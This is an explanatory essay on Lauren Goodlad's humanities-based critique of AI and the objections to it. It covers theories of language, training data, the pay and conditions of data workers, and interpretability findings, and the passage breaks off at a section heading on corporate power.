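# Lauren Goodlad's humanities-based approach to AI ethics and its critics

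## Who Lauren Goodlad is and what the Critical AI project does

Lauren M. E. Goodlad is a distinguished professor of English and comparative literature at Rutgers University, and her first field is Victorian literature. She chairs Critical AI @ Rutgers, a research initiative on artificial intelligence that began in 2018, and cofounded and edits the journal *Critical AI*. Goodlad holds that judging AI requires both technical knowledge and what humanities scholars know about language, history, and who gains and who loses when a technology spreads. She wants the public to share in that judgment rather than leave it to the companies that sell the systems. She calls this "humanities in the loop", adapting "human in the loop", the engineers' term for a person who checks an automated system's work.

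Few critics have answered Goodlad by name in print. Most of the dispute around her work concerns views she shares with others, above all the linguist Emily M. Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. In 2021 Bender, Gebru and colleagues argued that language models are "stochastic parrots", systems that put together likely sequences of words without understanding their meaning. Replies to that paper do not necessarily address Goodlad's own arguments.

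### A Victorianist's route to AI

In *Putting Humanities in the Loop*, University of California Press' August 2026 interview, Goodlad was asked why a Victorianist should study AI and replied by asking why not. Her longer answer is that the nineteenth century went through earlier versions of much that she objects to in the AI industry.

In autumn 2023, Goodlad pointed out in Rutgers School of Arts and Sciences' *Humanities professor leads interdisciplinary effort* that some of the mathematics behind today's AI systems is more than a century old. She traced linear regression to Francis Galton, a cousin of Charles Darwin who measured human bodies and faculties and coined the word "eugenics". Linear regression fits a straight line through measurements to predict one quantity, such as the height of grown children, from another, such as the height of their parents.

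Adrien-Marie Legendre published the method of least squares, the usual way to fit a regression line, in 1805, decades before Galton's work, in a study of the orbits of comets. Galton developed the idea of regression in the 1870s and 1880s while studying heredity. A method's origin also doesn't settle what it is good for, since epidemiologists use regression every day for purposes unrelated to eugenics. This is a general objection to arguments from origins, not a published reply to Goodlad. It doesn't address her narrower claim that the ambition to measure and rank human minds still influences how people talk about machine "intelligence".

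Her other comparisons are economic. Goodlad sees technology companies privatizing an online commons of text and images, as landowners once enclosed common land. AI companies rely on poorly paid people, many of them in the global south, to label and correct their material, much as Victorian factories relied on cheap labor. A few firms dominate AI, as a few once dominated railroads, oil and steel. Dickens and Trollope depicted the recurring investment bubbles of their time in their novels, and Goodlad sees another bubble in the money now going into generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other media, often through a chatbot).

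Goodlad pairs most of these abuses with the movements or laws that checked them: trade unions with the factories, anti-colonial movements with the empires, and antitrust laws with the railroad and oil companies. So her comparison is more a denial that anything about AI is inevitable than a prediction of disaster. It works less well as a verdict on the technology, since Britain kept its railways even though investors lost fortunes in the railway mania of the 1840s.

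### What a large language model is

Regression is also a reasonable starting point for explaining the technology. A straight line has two adjustable numbers, its slope and its height. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, has billions of adjustable numbers, which engineers call weights. Given a stretch of text, the model computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Kesting's *Large Language Models* similarly defines LLMs as models of how probable one string of words is compared with another.

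Training sets the model's weights. A company gathers an enormous amount of text, much of it copied from the web. Goodlad estimates that a person would need about 20,000 years to read it. A program feeds the model a passage, compares the model's probabilities with the actual next word, and adjusts every weight slightly to make that word more probable. Training lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct next word. This quantity is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. *Teaching Critical AI Literacies* (Goodlad and Stoerger, 2023), a guide for teachers that many people have since updated, describes what the weights hold after a vast number of these corrections as a compressed statistical representation of the text. To write, the system picks a probable next word, adds it to the passage, and repeats the process.

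A model with only this training continues text, so when asked for a recipe, it may produce more requests for recipes. Developers therefore adjust it with human feedback. First, people write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate those answers. Then the model produces several answers to one request, and people rank them. A second model learns from the rankings to predict which answers people will prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. As of 2026, developers also train models on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that runs, and use other models for some of the rating.

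Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described the human-feedback training method in a 2022 paper, which Goodlad and Stoerger cite for its admission that language models are "misaligned". In that paper, the word meant that a model trained to predict the next word of a web page will not reliably follow a user's instructions helpfully and safely. The teaching guide uses the word to support a broader conclusion, that chatbots depend on the hidden work of very many people, whom Goodlad calls data workers.

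### Alignment research, responsible AI and critical AI studies

Alignment researchers study the gap that Ouyang and colleagues described, and try to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. They use human feedback, test whether models deceive their users, examine the computations inside models, and look for ways to supervise systems more capable than today's. Many do this work because they fear that AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, a fear that divides them from many of Goodlad's allies.

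Responsible AI is more administrative. The term covers the programs companies and institutions use to manage AI's harms, such as statements of principle, reviews before a product's release, and rules about what employees or students may do with a chatbot. These programs mostly assume that the institution will use AI and try to make that use decent. Fisher's *Introduction* summarizes Rita Raley and Colin Milburn's complaint that university policies permit or even promote "appropriate" or "responsible" use without properly defining either word.

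Scholars in critical AI studies, Goodlad's own field, ask how AI works, where it came from and whom it serves, and they treat whether to use it at all as an open question. Goodlad insists that "critical" here means discerning, not necessarily hostile. In *Critical AI*, their introduction to a special issue of *American Literature*, Raley and Rhee (2023) say the field calls for technical literacy, including the ability to read code, and knowledge of AI's history and place in the economy. They also want scholars to work hands-on with the systems, in a lab, an archive or a classroom, before theorizing about them. That is a demanding standard for a literature department, which helps explain why Goodlad has so often worked with a computer scientist.

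### The project from 2018 to 2026

The Rutgers initiative brought computer scientists, biologists and philosophers together with literary scholars. In 2021 it ran workshops with the Australian National University, with funding from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the US government agency that funds humanities research. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 turned AI from a specialist topic into a problem for writing teachers generally.

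Goodlad and Samuel Baker, another literary scholar, responded early in 2023 with *Now the Humanities Can Disrupt "AI"*, an essay in the online magazine *Public Books*. They began with a toddler who needs only a few examples to tell a kangaroo from an elephant, and who knows that a kangaroo on a sippy cup is not an animal. Statistical models, they wrote, need thousands of examples and have no such ability. Models still train on far more material than any child sees, but a current chatbot that accepts images can usually tell a picture of a kangaroo on a cup from a real one. The essay's practical advice depends less on this example. Goodlad and Baker wanted humanists to join the discussions where technology entrepreneurs were already pitching their plans for the future, but they did not want educators to kill ChatGPT.

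The journal followed in October 2023. Goodlad introduced its first issue, "Data Worlds", with Katherine Bode, a digital humanities scholar at the Australian National University. According to Duke University Press' *Critical AI*, the journal's mission is to bring scholars, citizens and policy makers into the research and evaluation of digital technologies. Alongside humanists, its editors include Bender and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. But its technologists are largely critics of the industry, and no editor or adviser is listed as affiliated with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

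In April and October 2024, Goodlad and Matthew Stone, a Rutgers computer scientist who works on language processing, published a two-part special issue on LLMs and chatbots, including the harms they attribute to these systems. They subtitled it "Beyond Chatbot-K" to mock how companies use version numbers to suggest unstoppable progress. Goodlad told University of California Press in 2026 that she would still stand behind nearly every sentence in it. That is a bold claim, given how much chatbots have changed since 2024. It is easier to defend for the issue's arguments about ownership and labor than for anything the issue implies about what models cannot do.

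The project held its largest gathering, the Design Justice AI institute, between the two parts, at the University of Pretoria from 30 June to 13 July 2024. Design justice is an approach in which the people who will live with a technology help design it. Goodlad led the group that applied this approach to generative AI, with a $250,000 grant from the Mellon Foundation and partners in South Africa, Australia and the United States. The organizers chose Pretoria partly because most training data comes from speakers of English and other dominant languages, and they wanted to know what speakers of African languages stood to lose or gain. UConn Today's *Design Justice AI Initiative Encourages International Collaboration on Emerging Questions* describes the aim as finding inclusive uses for generative AI rather than rejecting it outright. At a "Discotech", short for "discovering technology", local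 people and visiting scholars tried out tools together. RegNet's *Innovative approaches to AI ethics at the Global Humanities Institute* reports that John Noel Viaña of the Australian National University, who spoke there on chatbots in mental health care, thought generative AI could encourage the use of Indigenous languages but could also entrench bias against marginalized groups.

A sequel, Design Justice Labs, publishes teaching materials and student research. The NEH funded it too, according to Goodlad's biography at the Institute for the Study of Global Racial Justice. In April 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, canceled one of her NEH grants. UCHRI's *Lauren Goodlad*, a profile from the University of California's humanities institute, does not name the grant, but the most likely candidate is the one for Design Justice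 Labs, since the NEH workshops with the Australian National University date from 2021. On 7 May 2026 a federal judge, Colleen McMahon, ruled the mass termination of NEH grants unlawful, and the NEH has begun to restore them, according to MTSU's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026). CBS News, citing the decision, reported that DOGE staff had not read the applications for the grants they flagged and had used ChatGPT to help write the reasons for ending them.

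Goodlad's most recent work turns from institutions to theory. In 2026 the journal *Representations* published her essay urging literary critics to think of language as something people do. The essay is related to her book in progress, *The Lifecycle of Writing Subjects*, about the future of human "poiesis" (Greek for making) now that generative AI is here. In *Toward a Critical Theory of Active Language*, Goodlad defines a "writing subject" as an active user of written language. She contrasts this person with the "generative AI user" whom Microsoft addressed when it added its Copilot chatbot to her word processor without asking her.

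### What she claims and what she does not

Goodlad's thesis has four parts, about language, data, labor and power. People use language because they have something to say to one another, and a model trained on what they have written does not understand language as they do. The training data is other people's work, which companies mostly took without consent, payment or credit, and adding more data does not make up for whatever it leaves out. Because the models lack understanding, they need many data workers to make them look smarter than they are. A handful of very rich companies now decide how AI enters schools and workplaces, though the decision should belong to everyone it affects.

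Goodlad does not reject AI altogether. She told University of California Press that she does not deny the good that can come of powerful pattern-finding, provided that the data is high quality and subject experts help curate it for a specific task. Her examples are climate science, radiology and drug development. Drug researchers also use generative models, some of them built much like the ones behind chatbots. Such models could in principle meet her conditions, which concern the choice of data and task and the involvement of experts.

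She says chatbots may suit certain auditing work, or computer science students who have already learned the core skills, and that nobody should shame people who enjoy talking to them. She objects to the policy of "AI first and fast", in which institutions adopt the technology before anyone has asked what it is for. She made that case in a talk at Duke University in September 2026. According to the abstract in the Franklin Humanities Institute's *Lauren Goodlad, "Teaching Critical AI Literacies"* (2026), students and teachers should study chatbots as researchers rather than as consumers.

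Goodlad rejects chatbots most firmly in her own field. In *Critical AI Literacy*, her slides for a July 2023 webinar, Goodlad (2023) expected teachers and students to find, in time, many good reasons to use some chatbots for the tasks at which they excel, but wrote that college writing was not one of those tasks. Yet she has since joined Stone in a project on design and the teaching of college writing, with a planning grant from the National Science Foundation. Research with Rutgers' *ReDDDoT Phase 1 Planning Grant*, a project description that matches the grant, proposes an agenda for generative AI that might enhance research and writing, with instructors and students taking part in the design.

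## Why Goodlad says language is not data

Goodlad's objection to chatbots in college writing rests on a theory of what writing is. She develops it in her *Representations* essay and in the companion piece on active language. She does not number her steps, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Language is something people do when they want others to grasp what they mean.
2. Language models train on the marks people leave behind, without the meanings.
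3. So models do not understand or use language as people do.
4. So anyone who treats a model's output as language loses sight of the people who write.

*Representations* printed her essay in a cluster on AI in issue 175.1. The contributors include a linguistic anthropologist, scholars of psychoanalysis and of the history of criticism, and a team of digital humanists whose theory of language models draws on the myth of Narcissus. Goodlad told University of California Press that several of the responses to her essay make the same basic points she does. The harder objections come from writers who were criticizing Bender, Gebru or the linguist Noam Chomsky.

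### Language as action

The idea that language is something people do goes back to J. L. Austin, an Oxford philosopher who pointed out in the 1950s that people often use words to act rather than describe. Someone who says "I promise to pay you back" makes a promise by saying it. The psycholinguist Herbert Clark extended the point to conversation in general. A guest who says "it's cold in here" succeeds only if the host recognizes that the guest wants the window shut. Goodlad borrows Clark's paraphrase of Austin, that people use language when they want "addressees to recognize what they mean".

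She calls this impulse *vouloir-dire*, a term she takes from the French philosopher Jacques Derrida. It is French for "to mean" and literally translates as "to want to say". Goodlad prefers it to "intention", a word literary critics have distrusted since the 1940s because a poet's private plans don't settle what a poem means. A person can want to say something without having a plan that fixes its meaning. For example, a student on a third draft may be trying to state the essay's claim without yet knowing what it is.

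Derrida is a risky ally, though. In the 1971 lecture that Goodlad cites, he argued that writing has to be able to function without its writer. A stranger who picks up a shopping list can read it, and even do the shopping, without knowing who wrote it. Derrida kept a place for intention but denied that it governs how the writing functions. Goodlad is right that he was thinking about use and not about a fixed system. But a defender of machine text can cite the same lecture to argue that if writing can function without its writer, it might not need to have had one.

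Goodlad's starting point is hard to deny as a description of what people usually do with language ("usually" is her own word), but it has serious opponents as a definition of language. Chomsky has long held that language is first of all an instrument of thought and that communication is a secondary use. The description is enough to show that a dataset leaves something out, but it does not show that text with no desire behind it falls outside language. Goodlad needs that stronger conclusion in her dispute with people who call a chatbot's output language.

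### Marks without meanings

Goodlad bases the claim about training data on the work of Ferdinand de Saussure, the Swiss founder of structural linguistics. Saussure held that a sign consists of a signifier, such as the sound or spelling "tree", and a signified, the concept of a tree. Goodlad says that models train on signifiers and not on signs, since a text file contains the letters t-r-e-e but not the concept.

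Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) had similarly argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that languages pair form with meaning, while the training data is only form. They drew on a 2020 paper in which Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a clever octopus listening in on the telegraph cable between two people stranded on separate islands. The octopus learns which signals tend to follow which, and uses this to impersonate one of the islanders. When the other islander, facing an angry bear, asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

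Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller can reply that this advice is secondhand, since the web is full of writing about bears. If so, their story no longer predicts an observable failure, and the case against machine understanding must rest on the theory of meaning alone.

This description of the training data is also out of date. Developers now train many models on captioned images too, which connect words to something besides other words, as do programming tasks with checkable results. This weakens the argument that models lack contact with the world more than it weakens Goodlad's, because Saussure's signified is a concept, not an object, and a photograph of a tree isn't a concept either. Human feedback is a harder problem for her. People rank one answer above another partly because of what the answers mean, so their rankings carry some information about meaning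 into the model. Goodlad would say that the understanding belongs to the data workers, and that the industry's need for them supports her case.

Some philosophers deny that language models work only with bare marks. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024) that strings of text have histories connecting them to things in the world, and that this may be enough for a model's words to refer. They built on a view that Saul Kripke made famous in the 1970s. A person who has heard only that Feynman was some physicist can still refer to him, because a chain of speakers leads back to people who knew him. On this view, reference doesn't depend on having the right concept in one's head, so a model might refer to Feynman too.

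Goodlad could answer with Kripke's condition that whoever picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has broken the chain. If models intend nothing, the chain might end at the training data. The question is then whether a model can have anything like an intention, and Mandelkern and Linzen's point about histories cannot settle that by itself. Even if they are right, a model could refer to Feynman without wanting to tell anyone anything about him.

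### What literary critics kept from Saussure

Goodlad's sharpest criticism is of her own profession. Saussure separated *langue*, a language as a shared system of signs, from *parole*, what people actually say with it. English has two words, "sheep" and "mutton", where French has only *mouton*, and this difference is a fact about langue. A farmer shouting "mind the sheep!" at a driver is an example of parole. Saussure made langue the object of his science, and Goodlad argues that literary critics followed him and neglected parole.

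Several of the theorists they admired had objected to the split. The Russian critic Mikhail Bakhtin and his circle complained that it cut language off from dialogue. Fredric Jameson, in *The Prison-House of Language* (1972), saw Saussure's failure to reunite the halves as a contradiction in his thought. Derrida turned toward written parole. But the American deconstructionists of the 1980s had inherited the habit of reading a poem as a self-contained object, and they treated each literary text as if it were a langue. In Goodlad's telling, this left their successors with a theory of texts but not of writing, even though those successors spend much of the semester coaching students through drafts.

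Goodlad's charge has some independent support. *Write, Rinse, Repeat*, an essay on Derrida's lecture in the journal *nonsite*, observes that most critics stopped caring about such questions long ago and fall back on stock positions when pressed. Cayley, in *Literature*, criticizes a related habit. He accepts that it is practical to proceed as if a novel were its text, but he calls identifying the two "textual idolatry" and argues that LLMs are built on that mistake on a massive scale. Underwood (2023), in *The Empirical Triumph of Theory*, comes close to the attitude Goodlad has in mind. He suggests that LLMs could look like a vindication of cultural theory, because they seem to confirm that language is a system that shapes what people can think, and he sees langue and parole at work whenever a user sends a prompt. Still, the charge is too broad for the whole discipline. Scholars of manuscripts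 and revision have studied the process of writing for decades, and Goodlad grants that literary studies is livelier than its leftover theory.

She also thinks "langue" is the wrong name for what an LLM contains. She compares the models with the "distributional hypothesis" of the American linguist Zellig Harris. Harris proposed in 1954 that one can describe a language completely by recording which words occur near which others, without considering meaning or history.

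Alvarado (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know*, shows how this works with the sentence "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dogs". For each word, list the two words on either side. "Fox" gets "quick", "brown", "jumped" and "over". A program can do this for all of Wikipedia, count the results, and compress each word's counts into a list of perhaps 200 numbers, called a vector. Words that keep similar company end up with similar vectors. In one such model the nearest neighbors of "queen" include "princess", "lady" and "Elizabeth". The vectors even support a kind of arithmetic:

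vector(king) − vector(man) + vector(woman) ≈ vector(queen)

The program had no definition of "queen." LLMs learn their own word vectors during training and then adjust each one to its context, so the vector for "bank" after "river" differs from the one after "savings."

Alvarado treats Harris and Saussure as sharing the dogma that signs need only other signs, but Goodlad separates them. For her, langue is an idealization of one whole language, and the concept matters because it contrasts with parole. An LLM is a statistical product of a particular collection of texts, which human workers then adjust. This seems right, and calling the model "langue" would hide the fact that a model trained on the posts of frequent internet users may well be biased toward their opinions in a way the English language is not.

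But the correction also slightly weakens her argument. If a model compresses what people actually wrote, it holds traces of parole, which the word "signifiers" doesn't adequately describe. Goodlad replies that the companies have stripped those traces of place, body, relationship and occasion, a loss that data positivists imagine more data can make up for. Alvarado goes further and says that such systems produce true sentences only by accident. That is too strong, because a system that answers nine out of ten chemistry questions correctly is not right by accident, whatever else it lacks.

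### What happens when a model writes a rhyme

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* makes two claims about how models write, and the evidence since 2021 supports them to very different degrees. Bender, Gebru and colleagues said first that a model's text has no communicative intent behind it. They said second that the text reflects no model of the world or of the reader's mind, and that the system stitches word sequences together "haphazardly".

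Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested something close to the second claim in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave a small Claude model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. It wrote that his hunger was like a starving rabbit. In the model's internal activity at the line break, before it had written any of the second line, the researchers found patterns corresponding to "rabbit" and "habit". When they suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted a pattern for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". So the pattern affected what the model wrote, and the model was choosing earlier words to suit a later one, whereas a system that merely chose one likely word after another might look for a rhyme only at the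 end of the line.

Such results expose what Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the "redescription fallacy", which is to infer that because developers trained a model to predict the next word, that is all it does. A training goal does not fully describe what the training produced. Their evidence includes subject-verb agreement. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a good model favors "are" over "is", though the nearest noun is singular. When researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's internal states, the model did worse on such sentences, which suggests that it had been using that information.

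Linguists disagree about how much this tells them about human language. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, defended their optimistic view of language models against 25 commentators. University of Maryland's *Maryland responds on linguistics and LLMs* (2026) lists several critical replies, including one by Sathvik Nair and Colin Phillips, who argue that a machine's word probabilities can't by themselves explain how people predict what comes next. There is also room to doubt how well anyone understands a model's internal workings. The Ideas Letter's *Reify This* notes that researchers often speak of "internal representations" of the world. It adds that Pope Leo, whose encyclical calls for more such research, concedes how little we know about them.

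Goodlad can accept the rhyme experiment and keep her main point. Choosing "rabbit" in advance is not the same as wanting to tell somebody about a rabbit, and chess programs also plan without wanting to say anything. But she can't keep the description of models as haphazard parrots, at least as an account of how they produce text. Her own claim that models do not understand language the way her readers do is safer, but it predicts very little about what chatbots will fail at. A model with no desire to say anything might still write a working program or prove a theorem.

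### The blank page

Goodlad opens her essay on active language with Winston Smith, the hero of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, to show what is at stake for writers. Smith sits down to start a diary, an act that could bring death or 25 years in a labor camp, while a telescreen that can watch him blares in the background. He finds that he has lost the power to express himself and has even forgotten what he had meant to say. Goodlad argues that Orwell's readers notice that, unlike Smith, they still have this power and are still writing subjects.

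In August 2025, Goodlad faced a blank Word document in which Microsoft had installed Copilot. She says the company had "interpellated" her, a term from the philosopher Louis Althusser. In his example, a policeman shouts "Hey, you there!" and the passer-by who turns around has accepted the role of a suspect. Copilot similarly addresses the user as someone who would like help producing text, before the user has tried to say anything.

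The comparison is uneven, since Smith risks a labor camp by keeping his diary and ignoring Copilot carries no such risk. It works better as a point about where in the writing process the interruption comes. The diary also supports Goodlad's argument more than she acknowledges. Smith wonders whom he is writing for and decides on people not yet born, so even a secret diary has an addressee.

Orwell's novel has a closer match for generative AI, however, and it complicates Goodlad's case. A machine called the versificator composes popular songs with no human involvement. Smith later hears a woman sing one of them as she hangs out washing, and she sings it so well that the rubbish becomes almost pleasant. Nobody meant anything by the words when the machine produced them, but she is using them, so in Goodlad's terms the song has become parole. A person who asks Copilot for a letter of complaint,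 corrects it and sends it also has something to say. Goodlad can object that this person has skipped the drafting that would have taught them what they thought. That is a serious worry about education, but it doesn't show that the letter isn't language.

Leif Weatherby, a scholar of German at New York University, says that the output is language. In *Language Machines* (2025), he accuses critics such as Bender of "remainder humanism", the habit of conceding that machines can do something and then insisting that people do it more truly, which leaves a smaller remainder with each new machine. In his interview with Manley, Weatherby returned to Saussure's idea that a word gets its value from its place among all the other words. "Sheep", for example, means something narrower than *mouton* because English also has "mutton". Models capture those relations, so in his view they capture language itself,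 though not intelligence. *Matthew Kirschenbaum reviews Language Machines* (2025) explains that this makes communicative intent a "second order property" of language, something people add to a system that already works.

Weatherby and Goodlad agree that literary scholars stopped thinking seriously about language, but he wants them to pay more attention to its structure and she wants them to pay more attention to its use. In her notes, Goodlad already answers a view like his by warning scholars not to mistake LLMs for langue made real. She could add that Weatherby conceded an important point when he told Manley that models do not learn in dialogue, which he accepts is central to how people acquire and use language.

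His main evidence is that neither teachers nor software can reliably tell machine text from human text. This shows less than he claims, because it concerns only the finished product, and Goodlad objects that critics look only at finished products. The two kinds of text may also be distinguishable in large samples. In *Cultural Collapse*, Heuser (2025) analyzed more than 15,000 AI-generated poems along with artificial bibliographic data and found the output more formulaic than anything in the historical record.

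Ryan Heuser, a digital humanist at Cambridge, nonetheless disagrees with Goodlad about intention. In a related article, *Generative Aesthetics*, he rejects both the stochastic parrots argument and an older one by the critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels. In 1982 they imagined waves leaving a stanza of Wordsworth on a beach, and argued that if nobody meant the marks, they only look like words. Heuser thinks literary critics were right to abandon this reliance on authors. He argues that a generated poem lacks meaning because it has no history, since it blends the verse of many periods into an idealized form that was not written in any of them. This challenges the first step of Goodlad's argument, that meaning depends on someone's desire to say something. But a literary history is largely a record of what particular people were trying to say on particular occasions, so the history Heuser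 finds missing overlaps a good deal with what Goodlad calls parole.

In *Surface Reading LLMs*, Bajohr (2025) raises a different worry, that critical AI studies may overlook how synthetic text changes the way people make meaning. Readers find meaning in such text whether or not anyone intended it. Bender, Gebru and colleagues had also noticed this and saw it as the source of the danger. They cite a Palestinian man who wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, which machine translation turned into "attack them" in Hebrew. Israeli police read the fluent translation, assumed he meant it, and arrested him.

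Bender, Gebru and colleagues argue that synthetic text lacks accountability because it can enter a conversation without anyone answering for its truth. This supports Goodlad's last step better than the absence of meaning does. An essay in Startwords expresses doubt that models are devoid of meaning, but supports Bender, Gebru and colleagues' view that researchers need to know which texts shape a model's response. One can agree with Weatherby about what language is and still ask who wrote the training data, who corrected the output and who will answer for it.

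## Data, labor and power, and the case against "responsible use"

Goodlad answers that the public wrote the data and nobody asked its permission, that badly paid workers correct the output, and that the few companies in charge answer to almost nobody. She and Matthew Stone surveyed the resulting harms in their 2024 introduction to "Beyond Chatbot-K". In later work, she lists harms that include heavy energy and water use, stereotypes, misinformation, the taking of copyrighted work, the exploitation of workers, and the manipulation of people who treat chatbots as companions. These claims are easier to test than her theory of language because many concern wages, court settlements and other financial matters.

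### More data, more certainty

In 2023 Goodlad and Katherine Bode criticized what they called "data positivism", the belief that more data brings more certain knowledge whatever the data leaves out. Suppose a historian wants to measure a city's opinions from its old newspapers, and the library has scanned the big dailies but not the immigrant weeklies. For an average taken over *n* randomly chosen pages,

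expected squared error = bias² + variance / *n*

Scanning ten times as many daily newspapers cuts the second term to a tenth but doesn't change the first, so the historian becomes more confident without correcting the mistake.

In her essay on active language, Goodlad makes this charge against the industry's scaling "laws", which she calls pseudo-scientific. These curves relate a model's average error in predicting the next word to its size and the amount of text it trains on. They are better science than she allows. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind used such curves to work out that the large models of the day were too big for the amount of text they were trained on. They then trained Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many weights as their earlier model Gopher but used more than four times as much text, and it beat Gopher on most tests. But the curves only predict error on text that resembles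 the training text, and a model can keep improving at that while learning nothing about people who rarely write online. Goodlad's objection therefore holds against anyone who treats a falling curve as progress toward complete knowledge, but it doesn't discredit the curves themselves.

Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, whose 2024 study Goodlad and Stoerger cite in the teaching guide, found a bias that grew with scale. They gave models similar statements in African American English and in standard American English and asked what the speaker was like. Although the prompts never mentioned race, the models attached harsher stereotypes to speakers of African American English and matched them with less prestigious jobs. Larger models handled the dialect better but showed stronger stereotypes. Training with human feedback made models more positive about Black people when the question was explicit,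 but did not remove the hidden association. Those models are now old, so the result can't be assumed for current ones.

Goodlad objects that companies scraped people's work without consent, credit or compensation. Writers have won some compensation. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). But the payment was for downloading pirated copies. Judge William Alsup had ruled that training on books was fair use, so the writers got money but no credit and no right to refuse.

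Her demand for consent is also in tension with her worry about concentrated power, because if companies had to license every text, the richest ones could most easily afford it. The guide mentions one possible solution, the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix's work on data trusts, in which trustees manage data for the people it came from.

By 2025, parts of the industry also no longer believed that more text was enough. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), a report hosted by the labeling company Scale AI, describes a "data wall," where developers have already scraped vast portions of the public text and quality now limits them more than quantity. The report proposes more human labeling as the remedy.

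### The people who correct the machine

Goodlad, Stoerger and their coauthors write that millions of hidden workers make AI "seem more intelligent than it is". This combines a claim about how companies treat workers with a claim about what the work achieves, and the evidence for the first claim is much stronger.

Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025), in *Data Work in Egypt*, surveyed several hundred people who label images, transcribe speech and do similar tasks on online platforms. These workers earned an average of $1.22 an hour, slightly above the $1.01 that the report gives as Egypt's average. They made only about $59 a month, well under half the minimum wage, but they worked just 12 hours a week. The hourly rate is therefore ordinary by local standards, and the instability of the work is a worse problem. Three-quarters needed the platform income to pay their bills, and for the largest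 group, earnings varied greatly from month to month. One worker described waiting 39 days for a platform to release a payment.

A much smaller survey in Kenya found a similar pattern. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports 57 responses, collected while workers feared for their jobs because Meta had ended a contract with the outsourcing company Sama. More than 1,000 people lost their jobs. Most respondents earned at least the legal minimum for comparable work, but only two in ten men, and no women, earned enough to cover living and working costs.

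Data work can be poorly paid in rich countries too. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 American data workers by the tech workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found median pay of $15 an hour for a 29-hour week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter of the workers relied on public assistance. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% were paid for such time.

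Oxford Economics describes a happier workforce. In its American survey, 84% of annotators had a degree, 94% had other professional or academic activities, and 91% said flexibility had attracted them to the work. A union is more likely to hear from people with grievances, while the Oxford Economics report, which appears on a labeling company's website, is unlikely to dwell on them. Degrees are also weak evidence of good pay, since 70% of the Egyptian workers had one too.

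Scale AI told AFP (2025) that it pays at least the minimum wage wherever it operates, and that it offers mental-health resources and an anonymous hotline. SOMO, a Dutch organization that investigates multinational companies, cites a 2025 report in which Scale AI workers in the Philippines said they earned less than the legal minimum for labeling data for Google's self-driving cars. SOMO also lists reported firings at GlobalLogic, a contractor on Google's Gemini models, after workers complained about pay and conditions.

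"Poorly paid" fits the newest part of this workforce less well. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees now training models. According to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, platforms advertised between $24 and $300 an hour for work in law, medicine and finance on 4 December 2026, though these figures don't show what workers earned. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", follows a writer, "Katya", who lost her marketing work to ChatGPT. An advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more led her to the training-data company Mercor. She was suspicious and didn't apply, but some weeks later, still out of work, she was invited to apply and joined a project. It stopped two days after she started, while she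 was saving the first and last months' rent for an apartment. Julián Posada, who studied Venezuelan data workers, argues in Hendrix's *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (2026) that gig-style terms are now reaching doctors and lawyers. Insecurity is more widespread than low pay, and Goodlad's case would be stronger if it led with insecurity.

The use of all this labor doesn't by itself show that models merely *seem* intelligent. Amazon's cashierless shops created an illusion of automation, because customers believed a machine was running the checkout while workers in India helped run it. But when a person ranks answers during training and the model later solves a new problem alone, the person has helped to produce an ability, much as a teacher does.

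DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, raises a further difficulty. For an experimental version called R1-Zero, the developers took a model that had trained only on predicting text and gave it mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. For each problem the model wrote a group of solutions, and a program gave each one a reward *r*, mostly for getting the right result. Each solution then received a score relative to its group:

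score = (*r* − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 solutions are right, and a right one earns 1 and a wrong one 0, each right solution scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the steps in high-scoring solutions more probable, without any person ranking the solutions. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard high-school competition, R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 71.0% correct. DeepSeek was not replying to Goodlad, so the example is an objection to the general claim about hidden labor.

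People still wrote the original text and the problems, though. R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and mixed languages, so for the finished R1 the developers added examples that human annotators had cleaned up, and trained it partly on human preferences. Most work also has no answer key. As 凤凰网 explains, a program can check whether code runs but can't check a financial analysis or an advertisement in the same way, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write detailed grading standards. Goodlad is right that the industry still depends on these people, but wrong to imply that their work mostly creates an appearance, at least in mathematics and programming.

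### A few companies and a great deal of money

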